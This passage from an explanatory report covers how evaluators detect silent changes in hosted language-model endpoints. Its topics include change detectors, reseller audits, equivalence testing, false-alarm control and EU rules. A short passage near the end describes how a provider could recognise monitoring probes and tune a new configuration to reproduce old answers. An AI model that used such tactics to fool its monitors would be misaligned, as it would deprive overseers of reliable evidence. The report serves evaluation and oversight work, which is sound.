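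The length of a temporary change is just as uncertain. If tests run every 30 days, a single low reading between two normal ones could come from a fault that lasted an hour or one that lasted almost 60 days.

A reading should be dated to when the model answered. Reviewers typically signed off on the interview scores about a week after the interviews, so a chart based on sign-off dates would show each change about a week late.

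### Joining different evaluators' points

A line through scores from different evaluators mixes changes in the model with the evaluator offset. This offset can be large even when reviewers use the same form, as they did in the interviewing study. One reviewer scored every batch, and a much stricter one joined on May 21. Their scores for the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations.

Between May 9 and August 10, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. After adjusting for who did the scoring, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.48. They could adjust for this because the two reviewers overlapped in nine batches. An evaluator who switches to a new harness should likewise run the old and new versions side by side for a while, and start a new line on the chart if that isn't possible.

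### Testing always at the same hour

The *d*/*T* rule assumes that the timing of faults is unrelated to the timing of tests. If a system performs worse from 2 to 6 every afternoon, a test at 3 every morning will never detect it. A daily test at a random hour has a one-in-six chance of falling in the bad period, and the chance that at least one test does so in a week is 72%.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for cycles in the scores of a pinned snapshot of GPT-4o. From August 5 to October 31, 2025, they sent it the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours. The average score was 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no significant drift over the three months. But they found six cycles, with periods from about nine hours to a week, and attributed 20% of the variance in the averages of each ten answers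 to them. Together, the cycles moved the score by up to 0.139 from peak to trough.

The published figures are weaker evidence of a real rhythm than they seem. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten should have a standard deviation of 0.082 through chance alone. The strengths reported for the six cycles imply that the averages had a standard deviation of about 0.083, so a real rhythm could explain little of the variation. Tschisgale and Wulff also compared each of nearly 90 frequencies with its own 5% threshold. Six crossed it, which is not many more than the four or so expected by chance. They acknowledge that they tested only one problem and did not show a cause.

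Varying the hour is still a sensible precaution because it requires no extra tests. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading tests evenly over one or more full weeks. Another option is to test every 25 hours, which covers each hour of the day once in 25 days. Testing at a fixed hour, however, keeps a daily rhythm from being mistaken for a change from one day to the next. An evaluator who wants both benefits can keep a fixed-hour test and add some runs at other times.

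### Carrying an old score forward

After the latest reading, there is no later one to limit the uncertainty about the score. People who quote that score as current assume, often without saying so, that nothing has changed since. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) gives the example of "Large language models achieve 68%", which turns a result about particular models on particular dates into a general claim in the present tense.

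Because publication is slow, a reader who treats a newly published score as a new reading could easily be wrong by many months. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications comparing language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications evaluated models that were at least a year old. These ages are counted from each model's release, so the tests themselves may have been more recent.

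Applying a result to newer models is riskier still. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that at most a fifth of the original effect remained. Another 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had become stronger. In a 2023 study, for example, 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, but the recent models that Queen and Zou tested on the same prompts rarely invented any.

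Most of the expired findings were failures that newer models no longer show, so applying them to current models would usually make those models look worse than they are. Susceptibility to jailbreaks had weakened but not disappeared. The judgments that findings had expired come from trend lines fitted across models, and a finding can count as expired even if the effect is still strong in some of them. These judgments also don't measure drift in a single model, since a finding about GPT-3.5 can remain true of GPT-3.5 even if it has expired.

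A score's age alone is a poor guide to when it needs replacing. Two of the Yi models that Fan and colleagues tested came out at the same time but differed by 13 points on ToxiGen, while two Gemma generations released about nine months apart differed by only 1.5. They recommend testing again whenever a materially new version appears, and say their data can't support a fixed number of months between tests that would suit every model. Evaluators also need to test hosted models regularly, because a provider may not announce a change.

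### When interpolation is reasonable

Interpolating between two readings is reasonable if the endpoint rarely changes and its changes tend to last. Two equal readings are then good evidence that the score stayed level between them, because a lasting change would show in the second reading unless another change cancelled it. These conditions are more likely to hold for a pinned snapshot than for an alias, and for an API test with fixed prompts and settings than for a test through a product.

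The rate of past changes also helps estimate whether an endpoint changed between two readings. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour and detected 37 likely changes in a combined 42.8 years of tracking, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur independently at this rate, an endpoint has an 81% chance of going 90 days without one.

The average hides large differences between providers. At Fireworks, with 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, the chance of no change is 58%. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes in a combined 6.9 years of tracking OpenAI endpoints. By the rule of three, the true rate there is unlikely to exceed 0.43 per year, so the chance of no change is probably at least 90%. These figures are only a starting point. They cover a few months in 2025, some changes do not affect scores, and the detector misses some faults. Results from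 a detector run on the endpoint itself during the gap would be better evidence than a provider's average (see the next section).

Interpolation also works better for some questions than for others. Twelve monthly readings give a fair estimate of a model's average score over a year, as long as their timing is unrelated to the faults. They will miss some faults and catch others, but the errors tend to cancel over many such series. Monthly readings can also show that the score fell below 70%, but they can't rule out a drop between readings. This matters especially for safety scores, because a few days of unsafe answers can do harm even if the yearly average looks fine.

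## Can cheap change detectors cover the gaps between evaluations?

Running a full benchmark every day is expensive, so most evaluators leave weeks or months between runs. A change detector is a cheap statistical test that can run during those gaps. It checks whether an endpoint still produces the same kind of output as before, but doesn't score the answers.

The cheapest detector would be a signal from the provider. OpenAI's older API can return a code called `system_fingerprint` with each answer, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 11,600 of these codes for each of six model names between March and May 2026, always sending the same request. The alias `gpt-4.1` returned 223 different codes, and even the most stable of the six, a pinned snapshot of GPT-4o, returned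 37. The code changes too often to be a useful alarm, so outsiders have to look for changes in the output itself.

### Comparing two samples of text

For any prompt, a model has a probability distribution over possible answers. An evaluator can collect answers now and test whether they could have come from the same distribution as answers collected earlier. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames the problem this way. The evaluator can also replace the earlier answers with answers generated from a model's published weights, to check whether a company hosting the model is serving it as published.

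Their test uses 20 to 25 prompts, such as short passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue. The old and new samples each contain about ten answers to each prompt. The test pairs answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. If nothing has changed, an old answer should match a new one at about as many positions as it matches another old one. Fewer matches between the samples than within them are evidence of a change.

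In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than $1, but the cost would add up if the audit were repeated every hour.

### Log-probability tracking, step by step

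An answer reveals only which token the sampling code picked, so estimating the probabilities behind it takes many answers. Some APIs will also return the probabilities themselves, as logarithms. The method that Chauvin and colleagues used to estimate how often endpoints change relies on these numbers:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output.
2. Record the log probabilities that the API returns for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. If a token is missing from one response, give it the lowest value in that response.
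3. Repeat the request several times and average the values for each token.
4. Do the same at a later time. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages, then average these differences over all tokens.
5. Pool the responses from both times, split them at random into two groups, and recalculate the result of step 4. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

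Suppose the API returns only two tokens, A and B, and the evaluator sends four requests in each period.

| | Log probabilities of A | Average | Log probabilities of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.70, −0.72, −0.69, −0.73 | −0.71 | −1.60, −1.58, −1.61, −1.61 | −1.60 |
| Tuesday | −0.80, −0.78, −0.81, −0.81 | −0.80 | −1.45, −1.47, −1.44, −1.44 | −1.45 |

The averages differ by 0.09 for A and 0.15 for B, so the test statistic is 0.12. Eight responses can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. Only the real split and the same split with the days swapped give a difference as large as 0.12, because Monday's and Tuesday's values don't overlap. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 3%, which is significant at the usual 5% level.

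In this example, A's probability fell from 49% to 45%. Someone who could see only the chosen tokens would need about 2,200 answers from each day for an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

### How well it works

To compare detectors, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them a little further, removing some of their weights, or adding random noise. They measured detection quality by the AUC, which is the probability that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

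| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the clearest advantage over the small benchmark is the roughly 2,400 times lower cost. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and assume that the evaluator sends each prompt once an hour. At that rate, collecting the ten responses per prompt used in these tests would take ten hours.

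The team's hourly monitoring of real endpoints, mentioned in the previous section, lasted more than four months. The table gives the results by provider.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
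| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

The ranking of providers is rough. If changes occur independently, the nine changes at Fireworks are consistent with a true rate of 1 to 4 per year, and the single change at xAI is consistent with a rate of almost zero to 2 per year. DeepSeek's row is based on about five weeks of data from one endpoint. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the same behavior every month because the weights file is fixed.

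No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected cases. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The alarm rule in this study was also much stricter than the test in the toy example. It compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's, and required the difference to be more than 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A difference of 1.0 means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. The rule would not have flagged the change from Monday to Tuesday, so the zero for OpenAI rules out large changes in the response to "x" but not small ones.

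### Prompts on the border between two answers

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In February 2026, some of the same researchers published *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method that needs only the text of the answer. The method uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

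When a model gives two tokens almost equal probability, tiny computational differences between identical requests decide which one it outputs at temperature zero, so the answer varies. If a small update raises one token's probability from 50% to 51%, the change is very hard to notice in ordinary sampling, but at temperature zero the model may now output that token every time.

The method first sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one distinct answer. It then samples each of these 50 times as a reference. Every later check sends five of the prompts three times each. If each prompt had two equally likely answers, a given prompt would get three identical answers 25% of the time. All five would do so by chance in only about 1 in 1,000 checks.

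On altered versions of nine small models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. The $2.20 covers 15 requests an hour, while the $0.14 for log-probability tracking covers only one, so the difference in cost between this method and log-probability tracking is smaller than it appears.

The researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they included models that had to reason before answering. In an earlier set of endpoints, they found many border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's service but none for the same model on Amazon Bedrock. The method failed on two gpt-oss endpoints on Bedrock because the API hid the model's reasoning, which included the first token.

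They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. At those endpoints' prices, hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. One of the eight changes matches a January 29, 2026 changelog entry in which Together AI announced that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would now go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. Two others may be related to a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model. They counted a change only if the new behaviour lasted at least four days, so they would have left out most temporary faults.

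### Auditing resellers

Resellers offer access to other companies' models, often at a discount or in countries the developer doesn't serve. They can save money by substituting a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven of the endpoints failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. For example, the model that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

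The same audit shows why an identity check can't replace a benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet the identity test classified all three resellers' endpoints as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results of Model Equality Testing depended on which prompts the auditors compared. It found no difference on competition mathematics but did find one on both sets of harmful requests.

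*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheaper audit based on how models answer questions that call for an arbitrary choice. For example, when asked to pick a number at random, each model picks certain numbers more often than others. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored reference of 1,000 answers per question, usually from the developer's own API. An audit costs $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models priced in the study.

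This was a controlled test on known models, not a survey of real resellers. With 250 requests, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of those four models. That average covers 15 substitutes and only one honest case, so it is weak evidence about false accusations. False accusations can be frequent when a reseller serves the right model but changes the settings. With a neutral system prompt or another minor change, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits. With moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer directly, DeepSeek's model passed at most 1%.

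A reseller can also serve the right model at a lower reasoning effort than the customer paid for. Token counts would normally help reveal this, but the reseller can falsify them. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) instead send the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the paid effort and once at a lower one. If the reseller treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and the chance that the paid one wins seven times in a row is 1/128.

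Six of the seven audited resellers failed to earn a certificate for at least one model. A failure alone doesn't prove cheating, since the method could certify only 20 of 27 models in the first place. A reseller could also earn a certificate without delivering in full. For example, one that reduced "max" effort to "high" but left "low" unchanged could still pass a comparison of "max" with "low".

### What an alarm means, and what silence means

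An alarm means that the outputs changed, but the change may not affect scores. In one case at Chutes, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints' outputs with the difference in the endpoints' accuracy on programming problems, and found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.39). The test statistic also doesn't distinguish improvements from declines.

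A hardware change may set off a detector. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that sends 800 short requests every few hours. In December 2025 it raised an alarm for a model hosted by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The switch was a real change in the served system, but nothing about it suggests that answers got worse.

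When a detector finds no change, that is also weak evidence about the parts of the system it doesn't test. A safety filter has no reason to block the prompt "x", so loosening the filter wouldn't change the response. A detector on Anthropic's API would have missed all three Claude Code problems of spring 2026, because they were in the product. A detector that checks one token can't show that a model has started to write shorter answers or lose track of long conversations.

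Rare routing errors are hard to detect too. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, as they initially did for Sonnet 4 in August 2025, a detector that sends one request an hour would reach that server on only about 18% of days. Even then, the single odd response would be averaged with 23 normal ones.

Finally, a provider could recognise the probes. An hourly request for one token after the letter "x" is easy to spot, and Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider could tune a new configuration to reproduce the old answers to known probes. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping their prompts private and regularly replacing some of them, running the old and new prompts together for a period before each change.

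### From an alarm to a full evaluation

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their detector to trigger more thorough investigations. To do this, an evaluator needs a baseline of several runs of the capability and safety panels, made before any alarm. After an alarm, the evaluator reruns the detector to see whether the change is still present, and immediately runs the same panels with the same harness. Comparing these results with the baseline question by question shows whether scores changed and in which direction.

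In the earlier example, a 15-day fault lowers the score on a 100-question panel by 5 points, and someone who runs the panel once every 90 days has a 10% chance of detecting it. If a detector has an 80% chance of noticing the fault within a day, the evaluator can respond by running the panel four times. With a precise baseline, the fall would be about six times the standard error, so the overall chance of measuring it rises to about 80%. The alarm also dates the change to within a day or two, whereas two readings 90 days apart date it with a standard error of 26 days.

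The benefit depends on keeping false alarms rare. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 440 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. Leshin and colleagues manage this trade-off with a method that resembles betting and adds up evidence over successive checks. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play. If the game is fair whenever the endpoint has not changed, raising an alarm at $20 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, no matter how many checks the evaluator runs.

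Small changes take longer to detect. Leshin and colleagues' detector caught a change of model at the next hourly check, but needed 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. A fault like the 16-hour one in Grok could be over by then. The evaluator would know that something had changed, but could no longer measure its effect on the scores.

Some endpoints are too unstable for this approach. In November 2025, nearly every check of one Kimi K2 model hosted by DeepInfra raised an alarm, while the same model on its developer's own service raised none. Running a full evaluation after each alarm would be pointless for such an endpoint, and frequent scheduled tests would be more useful. Endpoints that raise few or no alarms also need scheduled tests, which can reveal changes in filters, performance on long tasks and products that the detector doesn't test.

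## What evidence supports a claim that a score is stable?

When benchmark scores look flat and a change detector has raised no alarms, it is tempting to call an endpoint stable. People use that word for three different claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- "We detected no change."
- "Any change was smaller than 5 points."
- "Nothing changed."

Failing to detect a change in a score is not evidence that the change is small, because a small, noisy test rarely detects anything. Singh (2026) raises this objection in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* against developers who compress a model to make it cheaper to run and then call it equivalent to the original.

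For example, "we detected no change" was true of the trial in which NinjaHawk's LiveNerf project swapped Opus 5.5 for the older Opus 5.

Testing outputs cannot establish that nothing changed. A panel covers a tiny share of the requests people send, and a finite number of answers always leaves some margin of error. A provider can also replace hardware or code without affecting the answers. Equal scores don't show that the answers stayed the same, either. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons in which an original and a compressed model had answered the same questions. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models had got different questions right. Showing that nothing changed requires evidence about the system itself, such as the provider's deployment records, and a reason to trust that evidence.

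Outsiders can, however, test whether a change was smaller than a stated margin.

### How equivalence testing works

An ordinary test assumes that nothing changed and looks for evidence against that. An equivalence test assumes that the score changed by at least the equivalence margin, *m*, and looks for evidence against that instead:

1. Before collecting data, choose *m*, the largest change that would still count as stable.
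2. Measure the change and its standard error.
3. Calculate the 90% confidence interval, which is the change ± 1.645 standard errors.
4. Claim stability within *m* only if the whole interval lies between −*m* and +*m*.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to rule out a fall of *m* or more and a rise of *m* or more. If the score really fell by *m*, the whole interval would lie above −*m* only 5% of the time, so the risk of wrongly claiming stability is at most 5%.

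In LiveNerf's last ten-day window, accuracy fell by 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.8. The 90% interval for the change runs from about −4.5 to +1.5 points. This supports a claim of stability within 5 points but not within 3, because a fall of 4 points is still plausible. The table shows the same calculation for all of LiveNerf's comparisons.

| Comparison | 90% interval, in points | Did LiveNerf's rule find a change? | Stable within 5 points? | Stable within 3 points? |
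|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 11–20 against days 1–10 | −2.3 to +3.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Days 21–30 against days 1–10 | −4.5 to +1.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Medium effort against high | −10.6 to +2.2 | No | No | No |
| Low effort against high | −15.7 to −0.9 | No | No | No |
| Opus 5 against Opus 5.5 | −14.2 to +6.6 | No | No | No |

LiveNerf's rule gave the same result for normal operation and for all three deliberate changes. The equivalence test with a 5-point margin passed only the two periods of normal operation. The altered versions failed partly because their trials were short and their intervals were wide. The test should fail in such cases, because noisy data can't establish stability.

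These margins are only illustrations. LiveNerf set in advance its threshold for declaring a change, but NinjaHawk doesn't report an equivalence margin. Choosing a margin of 5 after seeing an interval that ends at −4.5 invalidates the 5% guarantee. The margin also applies only to LiveNerf's borderline questions and would correspond to a much smaller change on an ordinary benchmark.

A change can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *When LLMs get significantly worse* describes a test that can detect a 0.79% drop in accuracy. An evaluator who found such a drop, using a margin of 2 points, could correctly report both that the score had fallen and that it was stable within the margin.

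### Choosing a margin

The margin in an equivalence test should be the smallest change that would affect somebody's decision. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used these tests to compare eight models with similar scores. It set the margin at 5 points because the gap between this group and the next was 30 to 48 points, and it repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7. A 5-point margin chosen this way suits a buyer choosing between models, but it may be too wide for tracking one endpoint. It would treat as stable a 3-point loss, which is roughly what Anthropic measured in one evaluation after it limited the length of Claude Code's answers.

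A margin set in percentage points can be dangerous when unsafe acts are rare. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, but it means the model acts unsafely ten times as often. An upper limit on the rate itself is safer.

Singh audited 16 claims that compressed models were equivalent, taken from research papers, model cards and software documentation. None stated a numerical margin for equivalence in advance, and none came with question-by-question results for the tests it relied on. Singh says the claims can't be checked against a standard their authors had set, but doesn't call any of them false.

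Smaller margins require much more testing. For an 80% chance of confirming that an unchanged model is stable, the standard error of the change has to be at most

*m* / (1.645 + 1.282) = *m* / 2.93

The 1.282 allows for a 10% chance of failure on each side, because an unchanged model can appear to have risen or fallen too much. For the panel of 100 questions used in earlier examples, a margin of 5 points requires two runs on each date, a margin of 3 requires five, a margin of 2 requires 11, and a margin of 1 requires 43.

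Singh's planning table understates the number of questions needed to confirm equivalence. For an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within 2 points on MMLU, when the two models disagree on 14% of questions, the table lists 2,164 questions, but about 3,000 are needed. The formula uses 0.84 in place of 1.282, which leaves a 20% chance of failure on each side, so 2,164 questions give only a 60% chance.

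LiveNerf's windows were about the right size for a margin of 5 points. If the model had not changed at all, each window would have had a 74% chance of confirming that the score was stable within that margin. With a margin of 3 points, the chance would have been only 2%.

### False alarms in repeated tests

Every additional test is another chance of a false alarm. An evaluator who tests one unchanged endpoint every day at the 5% level will find a "significant" change about 18 times a year (0.05 × 365). With 16 endpoints, the number of models in GardenBench, that rises to about 290. If every test uses the same baseline, the alarms also tend to cluster, because a baseline that was too high by chance can make the endpoint look worse for months.

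*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested ways of detecting change in a model that grades other models' answers. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the series in which nothing changed. The Page-Hinkley test, which AI Stupid Level uses, kept false alarms within the limit when carefully calibrated, but it detected one real change in the grader only 8% of the time.

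Some public trackers set no false-alarm rate. The LLM Weather Report, for example, sends each model seven easy questions six times a day and compares each run only with the one before, according to its *About & Methodology*. If an unchanged model passed each question independently in 99% of runs, the site would record about 150 "regressions" for it each year. If a model started to fail a question permanently, the site would record one "regression" and could then mark the model "stable", because later runs would match the previous failure. The site does warn that a single failure may be noise.

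Evaluators can limit false alarms in several ways:

- **Fixed windows.** LiveNerf compares ten-day averages at the 1% level. A year of this would produce about 0.4 false alarms, but short faults are diluted.
- **A stricter threshold.** Dividing the 5% by 365 daily tests raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.8 standard errors. This makes the minimum detectable effect about two thirds larger.
- **A confirming run.** If an alarm counts only when an independent run on the same day is also significant in the same direction, 18 false alarms a year become about one every two years. This requires a precise baseline, since both runs share its error.
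- **A sequential test.** Methods such as Leshin and colleagues' betting test limit the risk over the whole series, however often the evaluator looks.

All of this evidence is stronger if the evaluator publishes the rules before the first test, including when the series will end. Someone who keeps extending a series until a change appears will eventually find one. LiveNerf was planned as a 30-day series and then extended to 45 days. NinjaHawk disclosed the extension and reported the first 30 days separately, so it does little harm.

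To claim that a score was within 5 points of the baseline on all 12 monthly test dates, an evaluator needs the score to pass a separate test on each date. The risk of a wrong claim stays at or below 5%, because any date on which the score was really outside the margin would have to pass its own test. But with LiveNerf's precision and independent errors, an unchanged model would pass all 12 tests only 3% of the time. Collecting about twice as many answers per date would raise that to 80%.

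### A workable design

To support a claim of stability, an evaluator could freeze a panel of 100 questions and run it once a week, at varying hours, with the same harness. Each quarter then has 13 runs. If nothing changes, a comparison of two quarters has nearly a 90% chance of confirming that their averages are within 2 points of each other. Weekly runs also leave shorter gaps between measurements than one large test per quarter. The evaluator should run a safety panel alongside this one, with both harmless and harmful prompts.

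At least one other evaluator should test the same endpoint on several of the same dates, using separately written code if possible. Comparing the results shows whether the evaluators find the same change over time, even if their scores differ.

Both should also run the panel on an open-weight model that they host themselves, keeping the weights, software and hardware fixed. If that model's score also changes, the harness is the likely cause. In an extreme example from Singh, changing the rule for extracting answers raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the model's outputs were the same.

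This control can't reveal a fault that affects only the hosted endpoint, such as an intermediary dropping the reasoning-effort setting. Subtracting the control's change from the hosted model's change also adds the control's noise to the result. It is therefore better to use the control to check for harness changes than to correct every score.

If a hosted model grades the answers, the evaluator also needs to rescore stored answers to check whether the grader has changed. Li tested this method with answers that people had already labelled. The method correctly identified an unannounced change of grader in all 60 trials. When a change to the grader's instructions also distorted the main scores, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 trials.

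The design also needs a trial on a deliberately degraded model, like those in LiveNerf, to show that the test can detect a change. Ideally, the degraded model should score lower by about the equivalence margin, and the trial should use as many answers as a normal comparison. With fewer answers, a missed change may only mean that the trial was too short.

Finally, evaluators should publish results that find no change. If 20 groups each test an unchanged endpoint once at the 5% level, on average one will falsely detect a change. If only that group publishes, readers will conclude that the model has changed. LiveNerf has published its null result with its raw logs and its departures from the plan.

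### What to record with each reading

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Endpoint | Provider, model name, whether it is an alias or a pinned snapshot, and any intermediary |
| Time | Start and end of the run, with the time zone |
| Panel | Version and number of questions |
| Harness | Versions of the code, prompts and any product, such as Claude Code |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and token limit, including defaults |
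| Safeguards | Whether the provider's filters were on |
| Grader | Marking rules, or the judge model and its version |
| Result | Score, standard error, number of runs and the result for each question |
| Failed requests | Number of errors, time-outs and empty answers, and how they were counted |
| Other signals | Median output tokens, response time and any version code the endpoint returned |
| Control | The open-weight model's score in the same session |
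| Raw answers | Where they are stored |

Results for individual questions cannot be recovered once they are discarded. Fan and colleagues kept only totals in their study of successive model versions, so they could not make paired comparisons. They have since changed their software to save the results for each question. They also recommend that safety scores be published with the exact model version and test date.

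### Cost, leaks and retired models

GardenBench costs under $50 a run, so running it daily would cost at most about $18,000 a year. Agent benchmarks are far more expensive. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite $2,829 for one run of the general-assistant test GAIA, $26,000 for testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and $40,000 for one round of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. That round covered nine models on nine benchmarks, at about $490 per combination. Repeating it monthly would cost $480,000 a year.

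One estimate is that the cost of benchmarking frontier models is rising 3- to 18-fold each year because of newer models and harder tests. Repeating the same panel on the same endpoint should cost about the same each time unless the provider changes its prices or the model starts writing longer answers.

Leaks are harder to prevent. GardenBench doesn't publish its questions, so that developers can't train on them by accident, but every test sends the questions to the providers. This can't affect a pinned snapshot as long as its weights stay fixed. An alias, however, may later point to a version that was trained on the panel, and the score could then rise without any general improvement. Evaluators can keep some questions in reserve for an occasional check. They can also publish pass-or-fail results by question number, which lets others repeat the statistics without seeing the questions.

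A series ends when the provider retires the endpoint. An evaluator can test the successor while the old model is still available, but should plot the successor's scores as a new series.

### Should providers announce every change?

There is a reasonable case for letting providers improve models without notice. Users benefit when a provider fixes a bug at once, as OpenAI did with the image fault in GPT-6 Sol. A mandatory notice period would have delayed that fix. Providers also make constant small changes to routing and hardware, most of which don't affect scores, so announcing each one would make the important notices easy to miss. Publishing details of a new safety filter could also help attackers.

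An update that improves a model on average can still break a particular use. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) argue that companies should test each update to a hosted model against their own requirements before adopting it, as they would for any other software component. In a trial with 25 prompts, they found that newer Claude models sometimes failed to follow required output formats. They also report that Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which they take as a sign of a hidden change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance is at least as likely an explanation.

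Chishti and colleagues' example requirements include perfect formatting, which would cause many false alarms. If an unchanged model makes a formatting mistake in 1% of answers, it has a 39% chance of making at least one mistake in 50 prompts. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. Their approach also requires a version that the company can keep using if the update fails, which an alias doesn't provide.

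It seems best for providers to offer both aliases, for people who want the latest improvements, and pinned snapshots, for people who need consistency. Providers could also publish a dated list of material changes shortly after making them, which would let evaluators compare their scores with known changes without delaying any fixes.

### Do official rules require repeated testing?

The European Union comes close to requiring repeated testing, but not in the form that a stability claim needs. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to assessing severe, large-scale risks throughout a model's life, including through monitoring after release and light evaluations at "trigger points", which the company may define by time.

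For its most capable models, a company must also send the EU's AI Office an updated risk report at least every six months. It may skip the update if the model's capabilities and behavioural tendencies have not changed. Repeated tests are supposed to establish whether they have, but the exemption doesn't specify which test to use or how large a difference counts as a change. If a deliberate change to the model seriously undermines the earlier safety case, the company must complete a full new assessment before releasing the change.

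The Code helps outside evaluators by requiring companies to give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable models and, in general, to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies also agree not to train on these evaluators' test questions without permission. These commitments don't automatically cover someone who only buys API access, and the Code doesn't require a fixed panel or dated public scores.

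According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing the Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

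In the United States, NIST has published a survey of the problem rather than a requirement. The survey, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on workshops and existing research. It reports that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring AI systems after release.

### What one, two and many readings can support

The claims in this table are examples. Each one in the middle column also depends on the readings being precise enough.

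| Readings | Claim they can support | Claim they can't support |
|---|---|---|
| One | "On March 3, this endpoint scored 75% on this panel, give or take 3 points." | "This model scores 75%." |
| Two, from different evaluators | "The published scores differ by 7 points." | "The model got 7 points worse." |
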